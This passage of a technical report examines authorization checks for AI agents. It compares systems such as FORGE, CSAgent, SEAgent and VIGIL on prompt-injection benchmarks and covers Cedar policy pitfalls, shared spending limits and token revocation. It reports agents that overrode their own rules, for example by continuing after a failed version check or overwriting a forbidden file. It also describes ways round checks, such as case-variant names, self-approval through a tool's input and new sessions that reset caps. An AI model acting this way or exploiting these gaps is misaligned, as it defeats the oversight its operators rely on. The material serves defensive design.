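In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's sales chatbot, to take data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of organisations. The tokens were genuine, so Salesforce treated the requests as coming from Drift. Monitoring the chatbot's conversations would not have caught the theft, because the attackers didn't go through the chatbot.

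The identity company Okta was also a target. Okta says someone tried to use a stolen token to access its Salesforce account and failed because Okta had restricted the network addresses from which Salesforce would accept connections. The check compared the connection's address with a list of permitted addresses in Okta's settings. Okta sells security products and has an interest in telling this story, but similar tokens worked at other companies, which makes this the clearest case of one fact about a request changing the outcome.

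Two of the five views can claim it. The list of addresses is a restriction written in advance, like a caveat on a macaroon, but the check also needs the address of the current request. Here is how each view would have dealt with the two incidents:

| Basis for the decision | Replit deletion | Drift token thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Stopped, if a separate checker had applied Lemkin's instruction | Not stopped |
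| Authority fixed in advance | Stopped, if the agent had no rights over the live database | Stopped by a token tied to an address; narrower rights would only have reduced the loss |
| Current facts | Stopped, if a check in front of the database had read a record of the freeze | Stopped, as at Okta |
| Action history | Stopped by a rule requiring approval before any deletion | Perhaps reduced, by a cap on exports |
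| Risk score | Perhaps stopped, if deletion was unusual for this agent | Perhaps stopped, if the score reacted to the new address in time |

A table like this is easy to fill in after an incident, once it is clear which rule the company needed. Nobody knows how much useful work the same rule would have blocked in the months before. Companies also have little reason to publish the attempts that their checks stopped, so Okta's account is unusual. In runs by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, agents could also do more than anyone had intended to authorize.

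### Recording what influenced an action

Experiments can measure the useful work lost as well as the harm prevented. Several of them test systems that record more than a chronological list of events. When a few agents work at once, it is hard to tell from the order of the log which event influenced which. FORGE, the system presented in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), therefore records a graph, with an arrow from each event to every later event that may depend on it. A message written by the model gets an arrow from every message that was in the model's context, and a tool's result gets one from the call that produced it.

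FORGE's policies are in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from a database of facts. One of the paper's examples, adapted here to the outsider's ticket, would look like this:

```
Tainted(e) :- OutsiderText(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- DeletesRecords(a), Tainted(a),
              not ReviewedBatch(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". An event is tainted if it contains an outsider's text or depends on another tainted event. FORGE denies a tainted deletion unless an engineer has reviewed the batch. Because the second rule refers to itself, taint can pass through any number of steps and from one agent to another. Deletions by an agent that received a summary of the ticket would need the review, but those by an agent working separately at the same time would not.

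Before each action, FORGE verifies the credentials of whoever the agent is acting for and adds their identity and roles to the facts. It waits until the graph includes everything that led to the action, then evaluates the policy. A denial overrides a permission, as in Cedar, and the company chooses what happens if the policy neither permits nor denies the action.

Everything an agent writes after reading an outside document counts as dependent on that document. Pistoia and colleagues' objection about irrelevant history therefore still applies to policies based only on taint.

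Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, use a graph as well. Their system, SEAgent, gives every agent, tool and database fixed labels and looks for forbidden paths between them. When it finds one, the policy determines whether to block the action, ask the user or let it continue. SEAgent also follows information across several rounds of conversation and between agents. An action *τ* is wrong, on their definition, if

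*τ* ∉ *T*(*q*)

where *T*(*q*) is the smallest set of actions that would fulfil the user's request *q*. Since nobody has this set when the agent starts work, the labels and path rules have to stand in for it.

### Stopping planted instructions

CSAgent, the operating-system service that checks actions against the user's purpose and current conditions, stopped nearly all the attacks on AgentDojo. Gong and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the model and compared it with an unprotected agent:

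| AgentDojo tasks | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | With CSAgent | Users' tasks completed under attack, unprotected | With CSAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 45.1% | 0.0% | 59.7% | 41.0% |
| Slack | 85.7% | 0.0% | 64.8% | 18.1% |
| Travel | 51.4% | 7.9% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| Workspace | 6.4% | 0.0% | 63.4% | 50.7% |
| Average | 47.2% | 2.0% | 53.8% | 35.5% |

On the Slack tasks, CSAgent blocked every attack, but the agent finished fewer than one task in five. Gong and colleagues had classed email and the web as untrusted, and many AgentDojo tasks depend on information from those sources. When a check fails in normal use, CSAgent asks the user or gives the agent a hint, but the test ended the task at the first failure. The completion rates are therefore probably too low, though the size of the error depends on how often users would have approved the action.

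An agent tested alongside CSAgent used policies that a model wrote during the task, much as in Conseca. Attacks on it succeeded 4.8% of the time, and it completed 33.2% of users' tasks. CSAgent's prewritten rules did slightly better on both measures.

Gong and colleagues ran two further security tests, on shell commands and Android apps, in which they paired users' requests with actions that didn't match them. CSAgent let through 0.11% of the mismatched actions in the shell test and 1.21% in the Android test. These tests measure whether CSAgent can detect a mismatch, but they don't include an attacker trying to steer a running agent. The headline figure, that CSAgent stops 99.36% of attacks, comes from a geometric mean of the three miss rates, which gives the lowest rate a lot of influence. An ordinary average would give 98.9%.

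Palumbo and colleagues ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o and compared several defences on the same agent. In the results below, every version of the agent also saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results, which is a simple defence in itself:

| Additional defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
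| A list of tools chosen from the request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, stricter policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, policy on each action's origins | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The stricter policy, taken from an earlier system called FIDES, forbids consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text. It also keeps confidential data from unauthorized recipients. The other policy checks whether the user asked for this kind of action and where its target came from, so an agent can still act after it has read a stranger's email. Both use the same graph, but the second policy lets the agent finish nearly twice as many tasks. How much an agent can do therefore depends a lot on how precisely a company's rules use the history.

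The list of tools comes close to the second view, since a model chooses it from the request before the agent starts. Compared with that list, the policy on origins prevented about 21 more successful attacks in 949 attempts, but the agent completed about 11 fewer of the 97 ordinary tasks. If one task in a thousand contained an attack, the policy on origins would be the better choice only if a successful attack did about 5,000 times as much harm as a completed task does good. The loss of a customer database might do that much harm, but a misdirected meeting invitation would not.

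These success rates include some attacks in which the agent attempted the harmful calls but FORGE blocked them all. When Palumbo and colleagues excluded these, the rates for the two policies fell to 0.3% and 0.2%. The remaining successes were in the agent's final reply to the user, which FORGE didn't check.

Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. They also say it completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent and took about as long. But they measured attacks on those two benchmarks and usefulness on two others, API-Bank and a set of multi-agent tasks from AWS. It's better to measure both on the same tasks because rules that stop every attack may also stop most of the work, as CSAgent's result on Slack shows.

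Palumbo and colleagues ran a smaller test with secret documents and GPT-4.1-mini. An agent with only a written instruction not to leak secrets sent top-secret material to an attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, the agent leaked nothing in five trials under any of three policy settings, and it still completed every harmless task. Five trials are very few, since a system that leaked 30% of the time would still have a 17% chance of passing all five.

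### Rules that span several steps

An agent can skip an approval or refund the wrong card even without planted instructions. Palumbo and colleagues tested for such errors on τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated customers under long written rules about bookings, cancellations and payments. The agent's prompt always included these rules. When FORGE was running, it also enforced a translated version of them. One rule blocked a booking with checked bags unless the customer had asked for bags, and others tracked the original payment method for an order.

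Three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) completed an average of 74.7% of the airline tasks without FORGE and 81.5% with it. On the retail tasks, the average rose from 86.3% to 87.4%. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

Nearly all the airline gain came from the 33 of 150 model-task combinations in which FORGE blocked at least one action. The success rate in these rose by 31 percentage points. The agent learned from a refusal what it had done wrong, and often corrected itself. So a check can make an agent more useful if the check's rules are right and the agent has an acceptable alternative.

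The third test used MALADE, a system of five GPT-4.1 agents that looks for links between drugs and illnesses. Before an agent could read the US drug regulator's label data, it needed a supervisor's approval in its current session, and its user needed the right role. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved requests in 15 trials. With FORGE, no unapproved requests got through. When blocked, the agents requested approval and tried again. The answer was right in all 15 trials with or without FORGE. Enforcing the rule made the agents follow the approval procedure, but the test included no harmful requests to block.

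*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces the rules written in an agent's skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and tools. A language model translates each rule into formal terms. A solver then compares it with the recorded tool calls, including the one the agent is about to make.

In their running example, an agent processes dashcam video for a self-driving car. It has to estimate how the camera itself is moving before it can pick out other moving objects. The rules require it to validate that estimate before another tool uses it. The agent instead validates only the final result, which has the right format but may hide a pedestrian. Each call looks fine by itself, and the fault is a step that never happened. With *e*′ ≺ *e* meaning that event *e*′ came before event *e*, the rule is

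uses(*e*, *x*) ⇒ there is some *e*′ ≺ *e* such that validates(*e*′, *x*)

The *x* must be the same on both sides, so validating the final result doesn't count as validating the estimate.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule and 80 did not. They ran three other checks on the same recordings. Two of these, Progent and a rule system called AgentSpec, judge each action as the agent proposes it. The third was Claude Opus 4.6 reading the whole run:

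| Check | Violations caught, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 reading the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The two systems that judge single actions missed about half the violations, which looks like strong evidence for using history. But most of VIGIL's advantage disappeared on AgentDojo, where it scored 94.2 on a scale that combines missed violations and false alarms, compared with 94.1 for the language model, 91.9 for AgentSpec and 89.9 for Progent. Li and colleagues explain that most violations in AgentDojo are visible in a single call. Results on AgentDojo therefore can't reveal much about the value of history.

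Their own set of runs favours VIGIL in turn, because they built part of it by searching a large collection for runs whose documentation contained an enforceable rule, which VIGIL needs. All 47 of Progent's false alarms were harmless calls missing from its list of permitted calls. The recordings also can't show whether an agent would have recovered from a refusal and finished its task.

Li and colleagues then tried VIGIL on 216 runs of skills published by companies and open-source projects. It raised 44 alerts, 34 of them for real violations. In one, a skill from the data company Databricks included an instruction to stop if a program was missing or out of date. The version check failed, but the agent continued. Another agent overwrote a file that its instructions said never to overwrite. As at Replit, the agents already had the relevant instructions in the conversation. The researchers had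 replaced the outside programs with harmless stand-ins, so no company lost anything.

### Which facts made the difference

To find out whether identity, time, system state or history matters, researchers would have to run an ablation, an experiment that removes one of them and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. None of the results above comes from an ablation of identity or time of day.

The tests on MALADE come closest to measuring the effect of an identity check, because the policy required a role as well as an approval. But the agents got their data once they had the approval, so the user evidently had the role throughout, and a policy that ignored roles would have given the same results. Ji and colleagues simulated a smart home in which only the owner's instructions may open the front door. When they mixed a guest's words with the owner's request, a model trained to resist planted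 instructions was still likely to open the door. This demonstration shows that a model can confuse one speaker's words with another's, but Ji and colleagues give no rate for the failure and don't measure how much an identity check would help.

There is no experimental evidence here on using the time of day in authorization decisions. Datalog has no built-in notion of time, and Palumbo and colleagues list time limits among the features they want to add. The case for refusing the 02:30 deletion therefore still depends on the argument that nobody would be awake to undo a mistake.

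The evidence for using system state is stronger. Wu and colleagues compared matched pairs in which the same approving model worked with and without a report of the command's effects, and almost nothing else differed. The report reduced both harm and false denials.

In an ablation, removing VIGIL's access to the values in commands and scripts, such as which file a command would change, cut the share of violations it caught from 95.8% to 63.9% and raised false alarms from 10.0% to 16.2% of harmless runs. A history that records only tool names is therefore much less useful, which also counts against behavioural baselines that rely mainly on the order of tools.

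Most of the other comparisons give the decision more facts and, at the same time, move it from the agent to a separate check. On τ²-Bench, the customer's request and the order details were already in the agent's conversation, so the improvement came from enforcing the rules. Wu and colleagues instead kept a model as the judge and changed only the facts it was given. A full comparison would run the same tasks in four versions, with either a model or a fixed rule deciding, and with or without the extra facts.

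### False denials and delays

VIGIL wrongly flagged 8 of 80 harmless runs, or 10%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 5% and 19%. Anthropic's auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of calls, which sounds far better, but one run can contain many calls. If a run has 25 calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false denial is

1 − 0.996²⁵ ≈ 9.5%

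So the two rates may be much closer than they look.

Some of VIGIL's false alarms came from errors in translating rules into formal versions. One skill had a rule about changing calendar entries in bulk, but the formal version left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that moved a single meeting. The violations it missed often happened inside scripts. In one case, an agent ran a script that deleted a file without the required check, and VIGIL recorded only the call that started the script.

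The checks themselves take very little time. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE typically reached a decision in 0.19 milliseconds, or 0.72 milliseconds including the communication with the agent. Most of the delay comes from language models, either because they translate the rules or because a refused agent has to think again:

| System and test | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
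| FORGE, airline tasks | 67.1 seconds | 70.7 seconds |
| FORGE, MALADE | 59.4 seconds | 67.3 seconds |
| FORGE, AgentDojo, policy on origins | 5.9 seconds | 7.7 seconds |
| FORGE, AgentDojo, stricter policy | 5.9 seconds | 10.2 seconds |

These are averages, which a few slow tasks can raise. With the policy on origins, the median AgentDojo task took about 6% longer, although the average time rose by 30%. Most users would hardly notice the check, but a few would wait much longer.

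VIGIL added 4.4 seconds per run, including 4.1 seconds to translate the rules. A company could translate each skill's rules once and save the result, which would leave about 0.3 seconds per run for the solver. CSAgent slowed the agent by 48% on AgentDojo and by less than 5% on the other two benchmarks. Gong and colleagues report an average slowdown of 6.8%. This is presumably another geometric mean, because the 48% on AgentDojo would put an ordinary average of the three above 16%.

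### Tests in which permissions change

Only one of the five variants of the deletion request, the outsider's ticket, resembles the attacks in AgentDojo. A system could get a perfect score on AgentDojo without handling a contract that ended yesterday, a failed backup or a freeze that starts halfway through the job. Good results there are therefore little evidence of how a system handles most of the runtime context in this dispute.

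In their survey of November 2026, Zhou and Zhang propose a different kind of benchmark, in which each task comes with an explicit statement of what the user has authorized, and the effects of the agent's actions are scored under a separate set of rules. An agent could then choose any plan within its authority. For example, it wouldn't lose marks for archiving inactive customers' records on the company's own machines when the test's designer had expected it to use an outside service.

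Better tests would also change conditions during the run. A user might withdraw permission, a source of information might change, or a service might fail to confirm that it had carried out a request. Suppose two agents share permission to buy one item, and the first agent's order times out. If the second agent then buys one, the pair may have exceeded their limit, because the first order may have gone through. A test in which every service answers promptly would not expose this problem.

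Zhou and Zhang also want to measure permissions that the agent never uses. An operations agent that could delete the payments database, but doesn't, looks safe in an ordinary test. Their benchmark would count that unused permission as a fault, because the agent might use it if given a different prompt or a later model. It would also include cases where a credential has lost a limit that the user set, such as the name of the only permitted recipient.

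Zhou and Zhang would separately report forbidden requests that the system blocked, forbidden actions that went ahead and permitted plans that it wrongly refused, since a single success rate can hide these differences. They would also record how often the system interrupted the user, how long its decisions took and how much extra text the models had to process.

Such a benchmark could also supply the missing ablations if researchers ran every task once with all the runtime context and once with each of the four kinds removed. Each task would need five versions, and the benchmark would need many tasks, because even a system that let no forbidden action through in 300 independent attempts could have a true failure rate as high as about 1%.

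## Whether the records can be trusted and are still current

In the experiments, researchers mostly set up or measured the facts their checks used, but a company's check has to rely on a staff directory, a change calendar and a backup log that other people maintain for other purposes. A contractor may stay in the directory for a week after leaving, and a backup job may report success after copying an empty file.

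Supporters of fixed authority can fairly object that each extra fact gives the check another way to go wrong. Suppose a rule uses five values, each right 99.5% of the time, and the errors are independent. The share of decisions with at least one wrong value is

1 − 0.995⁵ ≈ 2.5%

Most of these errors won't change the answer, but an attacker only has to falsify one value that does.

### Where each fact should come from

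The best source for a fact is usually the system that already keeps the official record of it. The fact should reach the decision point by a route the agent can't alter.

| Fact | Source | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking, and for whom | Login system | The company hasn't closed a former contractor's account |
| Time | The decision point's own clock | The clock has drifted |
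| Freeze and backup status | Change calendar and backup system | Nobody entered the freeze |
| What the agent has done | The enforcement point's own record | The agent used a route with no enforcement point |

In a demonstration on the AWS Security Blog, the login system adds facts about the user to her token. The service that hosts the agent validates this token and issues a second one that binds the user's identity to the agent's. It starts the agent only after issuing the second token, so nothing the model reads later can change those facts.

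The agent is a poor source for any of these facts. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for checks on agents, treats the whole orchestrator, including its memory and prompt templates, as possibly compromised because it processes text from outsiders. If the orchestrator copies "backup succeeded" from the agent's notes into the context record, that record is no better evidence than the model's own output. The agent can still supply a backup's reference number, as long as the gateway looks up the result itself.

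A rule can also fail to match a genuine value that is written in a different form. Cedar's *Security requirement* describes a service that accepts the same identifier with or without dashes and in upper or lower case. A forbid rule written for one form doesn't match the others, so a caller can get the forbidden object by rewriting its identifier. A model that writes "CUSTOMERS" could likewise get past a rule about "customers" if the database ignores case and a broader policy permits the call. The gateway should convert names to one standard form before requesting a decision.

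### Evidence and authority

Even a correct fact may not give anyone permission. Zhou and Zhang distinguish evidence that settles a choice within an existing grant from authority to expand the grant. A trusted directory can identify Alice as the recipient the user approved, but a retrieved document can't add Bob as a recipient. For the record deletion, the backup log is evidence that staff could restore the rows. Only someone with authority over the table, such as its owner, can decide to delete them without a backup.

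Restricting a source to short answers doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a workflow queries a source about whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". A one-word answer leaves little room for an injected instruction, but as Zhou and Zhang point out, it may still determine whether confidential data leave the company. So the system has to check that the source has the right to approve the release.

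Rule writers can easily get this wrong. In the AWS article republished by HKU SPACE, a banking agent needs an advisor's approval for any trade of $25,000 or more. The sample rule looks for a completed call to an approval tool whose input included the status "approved". But the caller writes the input, so an agent with permission to call that tool could approve its own trade. The share-sale rule described earlier checks the tool's output instead, which is safer if a person decides what that output is. The banking rule also doesn't compare the approved trade with the one the agent is about to make, so approval for a $30,000 trade would also cover a $300,000 trade.

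A person's approval can be unreliable too. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts or showed users one action while the software ran another. An approval record should therefore identify the exact action the person saw.

Agents can blur the difference between evidence and authority when they summarise documents. A summary may mix facts with someone's approval, so a later reader can't tell who approved what. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each claim to its source and recording which decisions that source may influence. A user can also give a source limited authority beforehand, for example by letting the agent follow instructions in a manager's task list, but only for a fixed set of actions.

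### When a value is missing

As mentioned earlier, Cedar skips a policy that fails because a value is missing. The result depends on what kind of policy it skips:

| Policy that needs the missing value | Effect of skipping it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Removes a permission | Deny, unless another policy permits the request |
| Forbid | Removes a prohibition | Allow, if a permit matches and no other forbid does |

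The blog One Cloud Please describes a case in which one Cedar policy permits connections to every endpoint and another forbids connections to the administrators' endpoint unless `viaAdminNetwork` is true. The application sets this value to true for calls from the administrators' network but omits it for all other calls. The missing value causes an error, so Cedar skips the forbid policy and returns Allow for the calls that policy was meant to stop.

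The author can prevent this by testing for the value with `has`, as in the earlier rule about freezes and backups. The application could also send the value every time, setting it to false when necessary.

As a third repair, the software that calls Cedar could refuse any request that Cedar allows but reports errors for. This catches mistakes that nobody has noticed, but one faulty policy could then make an application refuse everything, which Cedar's designers wanted to avoid. Cedar's response lists the policies that failed, so the software could instead refuse only if one of them was a forbid policy.

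Cedar can also check policies against a schema, which describes the values each request should contain. According to Cedar, this check flags references to undefined attributes, so it would catch a misspelled `change_freeze` before the policy went live. The check can't guarantee that the calendar will be working when the agent makes a request.

A missing history causes similar trouble. If the history is empty, a rule that requires an earlier approval refuses the action, but a rule that blocks deletions after the agent has read an outsider's ticket allows them even if the agent has read one. The sources differ on how the gateway handles a request with no session number. According to the AWS documentation, the request fails with an error if the policy engine has any history rules. According to the article at HKU SPACE, the gateway generates a new number and evaluates the request against an empty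 history. A company should test its own gateway, because only the first behaviour fails closed.

A gateway can respond safely to missing information by deferring an action instead of refusing it. Errico proposes this when the facts are insufficient or contradict each other. If the change calendar is unreachable, the gateway could hold the deletion for ten minutes and check the calendar again before involving a person. But an agent restarting a failed server may not be able to wait, so the company needs to choose a response for each kind of action.

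### Three transfers at once

A complete and genuine log can still be behind events. InfoQ describes an example in which an agent may transfer at most $5,000 and requests three transfers of $2,000 each before any of them completes. One version of the rule adds up completed responses, and the other adds up requests, including the current one:

| Event | Total of completed responses | Decision | Total of requests | Decision |
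|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second request | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third request | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |
| Money transferred in the end | $6,000 | | $4,000 | |

Waiting for each transfer to finish wouldn't alone fix the first rule, because the completed total would be only $4,000 at the third request. The rule would also have to add the amount of the current request. Even then, it would work only for transfers made one at a time, and agents often make several calls at once. According to HKU SPACE's article, AgentCore handles only one authorization request at a time in each session. That doesn't help here, because the gateway can still make all three decisions before the first transfer finishes.

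Adding up requests can also block a transfer that would have stayed within the cap, because the amount of an earlier transfer still counts even if the bank rejected it after the gateway had allowed it.

Whether a rule should count an action when it is requested or when it completes depends on whether the action reduces or expands the agent's authority. A rule should count spending when the agent requests it, since the money may already be on its way, but count an approval only after the approver has answered. AWS's sample rule for single-use approvals handles the approval correctly, but it allows a transfer if none has completed since the approval, so two transfers requested together can both use the same approval. If the rule counted requested transfers instead, each transfer would block itself, as in the cooling-off rule.

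### One purchase and two agents

A similar problem arises when agents share a limit. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to buy one item, and the agent delegates the purchase to two other agents that may each buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they can buy two.

A shared counter isn't enough if each agent reads it and updates it in separate steps, because both can see one remaining item before either buys it. Zhou and Zhang recommend an atomic reservation, which checks the remaining quantity and sets part of it aside in one indivisible step. For a limit *L*, the system keeps three quantities such that

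available + reserved + spent = *L*

An agent can place an order only after moving enough from "available" to "reserved". That quantity moves to "spent" when the shop confirms the purchase, or back to "available" if the shop confirms that no purchase took place.

Here is the example with *L* = 1. The first agent's order times out, and the user then withdraws permission:

| Event | Available | Reserved | Spent |
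|---|---|---|---|
| The task starts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent A reserves the item | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent B tries to reserve it, and the system refuses | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent A's order times out | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The user withdraws permission | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The shop confirms agent A's order | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The timeout doesn't change the quantities, because the order may still have gone through. If the system released the reservation at that point, agent B could buy a second item, but if the reservation were never released, one lost confirmation could hold up the task indefinitely. A person or program therefore has to ask the shop whether the order went through.

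Withdrawing permission stops agent A from trying again but doesn't cancel the original order. Zhou and Zhang would keep a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the version of the grant that authorized it.

Shops can prevent duplicate orders if each attempt carries the same identifier. This works well with ordinary software, which normally resends the same request. But after a timeout, an agent may split the order or try another shop, and the identifier no longer matches. In this example, the reservation still prevents a second purchase, because the other shop's order also needs a reservation and nothing is available. The reservation works only if every route to a purchase goes through the same record.

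### Between the check and the effect

A gateway might check the change calendar two seconds before noon, find no freeze in force and correctly allow a deletion. If the database is busy, the deletion may not run until twenty seconds after noon, when a freeze has begun.

A freshness rule can miss the delay between the check and the action. In one of the banking examples at HKU SPACE, the agent may trade only if it has looked up a market price in the past 30 seconds. A price that is 29 seconds old when the gateway checks it will be 34 seconds old if the trade takes another five seconds. The rule also accepts a recent price for any stock, so looking up stock B would permit a trade in stock A.

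The age that matters is the age when the action takes effect:

age at effect = delay in recording + time in a cache + time from check to effect

If a freeze takes 60 seconds to appear in the calendar, the gateway stores the calendar's answer for 30 seconds, and the deletion starts five seconds after the check, the agent can start deleting records up to 95 seconds after the company declares a freeze.

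The best repair, where possible, is to make the check part of the action. For example, the database could delete each row in the approved batch only if its status is still "inactive", checking and deleting in a single step. A customer who reactivates her account just before the deletion would then keep her record. An administrator may also point the name "customers" at a different table after the gateway has approved the call. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that identifies the actual object before the decision and confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same object.

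A change freeze is harder to handle this way, because the calendar and the customer records are in different systems. The company could instead stop approving deletions shortly before the freeze. If a deletion can take up to ten minutes from approval to completion, the last approval should come no later than 11:50.

### Withdrawing permission during a task

If Silva's contract ends while the agent is working, what the company can still prevent depends on how far the work has got. Here are the stages that Zhou and Zhang distinguish, applied to an agent that reads customer records, deletes some and sends a report:

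| Stage | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| The agent hasn't read a record yet | Refuse the read |
| The agent has stored a copy | Restrict how the agent uses or shares it |
| The database has received a deletion request | Ask the database to cancel it |
| Somebody has received the report | Nothing that changing access rights can achieve |

An agent that loses one user may still have others who depend on it. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that represents delegations as a graph. When somebody withdraws a delegation, an agent keeps its access only if an independent chain of authority still leads to it. The checking agent could therefore keep working for another administrator after it stopped working for Silva.

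A service can reject a token because of a change, such as a closed account or a password reset, only after it receives notice of that change. Ordinary access tokens commonly last about an hour, and a service that checks only the expiry time will accept one until then. With continuous access evaluation, the login system notifies participating services of important changes. The service then rejects the old token, and the client has to request another from the login system.

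According to Microsoft's documentation, notification in its version is close to immediate but can take up to 15 minutes. Changes of network address take effect at once because the service detects the address directly. Since services no longer have to wait for tokens to expire, Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours. The longer lifetime reduces interruptions but makes the notifications much more important.

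Fifteen minutes is short for an employee and long for an agent. If the operations agent makes one call every two seconds, it can make this many calls after the contract ends:

| How the service learns of the change | Longest delay | Calls in that time |
|---|---|---|
| The token expires after an hour | 60 minutes | 1,800 |
| Continuous access evaluation | 15 minutes | 450 |
| The agent must renew a 30-second token | 30 seconds | 15 |
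| The service checks the directory for every call | A single call | At most 1 |

These figures assume that somebody updates the directory the moment the contract ends. If the personnel office doesn't do this until Monday, all four methods let the agent work through the weekend. Continuous access evaluation passes on only changes to accounts, sessions and devices, so a company that wants to announce a change freeze the same way has to build that itself.

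Permission can also lapse without any notification. In another banking example at HKU SPACE, the agent loses the right to trade 15 minutes after its last contact with the advisor. This limits how long an agent can act unattended, provided the agent can't create the record of contact itself.

When a company adds or updates a history rule in AgentCore, the service ends every open session, because the recorded events no longer match the current rules. According to AWS, the new session starts with an empty history. Suppose the agent reads an outsider's ticket and the company then tightens an unrelated history rule. The ticket rule would now allow an unreviewed deletion, even though the ticket's text could still be in the agent's conversation. The company should therefore start a new conversation along with the new session.

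### A limit on a session, not on a caller

AgentCore's history covers only one session, and the calling application chooses the session ID. A $5,000 cap on transfers in a session therefore allows $50,000 across ten sessions. AWS warns in its documentation that a determined caller can get around such a limit by starting a new session, which resets the count.

AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* discusses how widely to draw a session:

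| A new session number for each | Effect |
|---|---|
| Request | History rules have nothing to look back on |
| Task | Rules follow one job, but the application must keep track of which job is which |
| Conversation | Limits start afresh with each conversation |
| User | Limits apply across all her conversations, so unrelated tasks affect each other |

AWS recommends starting with one session per conversation and using one per user for daily limits. With one per user, a ticket that Silva's agent read in the morning would still hold up an unrelated deletion in the afternoon. All her agents would also have to queue for decisions, because a session allows only one authorization request at a time. The application still chooses the number, so the bank or payment service, which handles every transfer from the account, should enforce any strict spending limit.

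AgentCore combines the session number with the caller's verified identity, so two people who use the same number have separate histories. This protects their privacy and stops one from using up the other's limit, but the histories stay separate even when the two work together. If Silva's agent reads the ticket and marks the accounts inactive, and a colleague's agent then deletes them, the colleague's history has no record of the first two steps. On a gateway without authentication, everyone who uses the same session number shares one history, and AWS calls history rules there advisory only.

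### Keeping identity from one service to the next

A request may go from Silva through a gateway to the agent, and then back through the gateway to a tool. If the agent's request to the tool identified only the agent's host, the gateway couldn't connect it with Silva's history. AgentCore therefore issues a signed token that contains the session number and the original caller. Before the agent calls a tool, the host exchanges this token for a new one containing the same two values. Each token lasts 15 minutes, and neither the agent nor any service in between can alter it.

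The chain breaks if one component doesn't pass the token on. AgentCore's own components do this automatically, but a company that routes requests through its own servers has to add code for it. According to AWS, history rules also don't control requests between a gateway and an agent's host if the two are in different AWS accounts or regions, so the gateway and everything it calls have to be in the same account and region. Companies often keep their live systems in a separate account to limit damage, which could stop their history rules from working.

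### A log that people can rely on

A history rule is reliable only if the log it uses is accurate. InfoQ reports that, according to Dogwood's repository, anyone who runs the language themselves needs trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and consistent names for tools and fields. A false timestamp could make an old approval look recent. Renaming a tool could also break a rule without any attack, because a rule that looks for *read_ticket* won't match events from *open_ticket*.

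Errico also wants a tamper-evident receipt for each decision that ties together the action, the context, the decision and the outcome. The context is useful because "allow" alone can't show an investigator whether the policy was wrong or the backup log was. One common way to make tampering evident is to compute a short code for each record that also depends on the code before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, record *n*)

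*H* is a public function whose output changes if anything in its input changes. If somebody edits record 12, every code from *h*₁₂ onwards stops matching. But anyone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute all the codes, so the company should regularly store the latest code somewhere else. The codes also can't show that a record was true when the system wrote it, or that the log includes every action.

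The same log can become a store of sensitive data. In AgentCore, the event for a successful call contains the tool's declared inputs and outputs, so looking up a customer may copy her details into the history. The ticket rule needs only a record that the agent read an outsider's ticket, a record that an engineer approved a particular batch, and the times of both. A company can keep the history small by having its tools return only the fields that its rules and the agent need.

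How long to keep records is also a compromise. Mozilla keeps only in memory the session ledger that Firefox's security policies use, and clears it when the browser restarts. This leaves little for a thief to find, but the policies can't use anything recorded before the restart. AgentCore deletes events from its history after 24 hours. Investigators may need records for months, so a company could keep a short, detailed history for its rules and a longer log with fewer personal details for investigations. A provider that serves several companies must also keep each one's history out of the others' decisions and logs.

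If the company is deleting the customer records because the law requires it to, a log that keeps a copy of each deleted row would leave the company still holding the data. The log normally needs only the batch number, the number of rows and the name of the person who approved the deletion.
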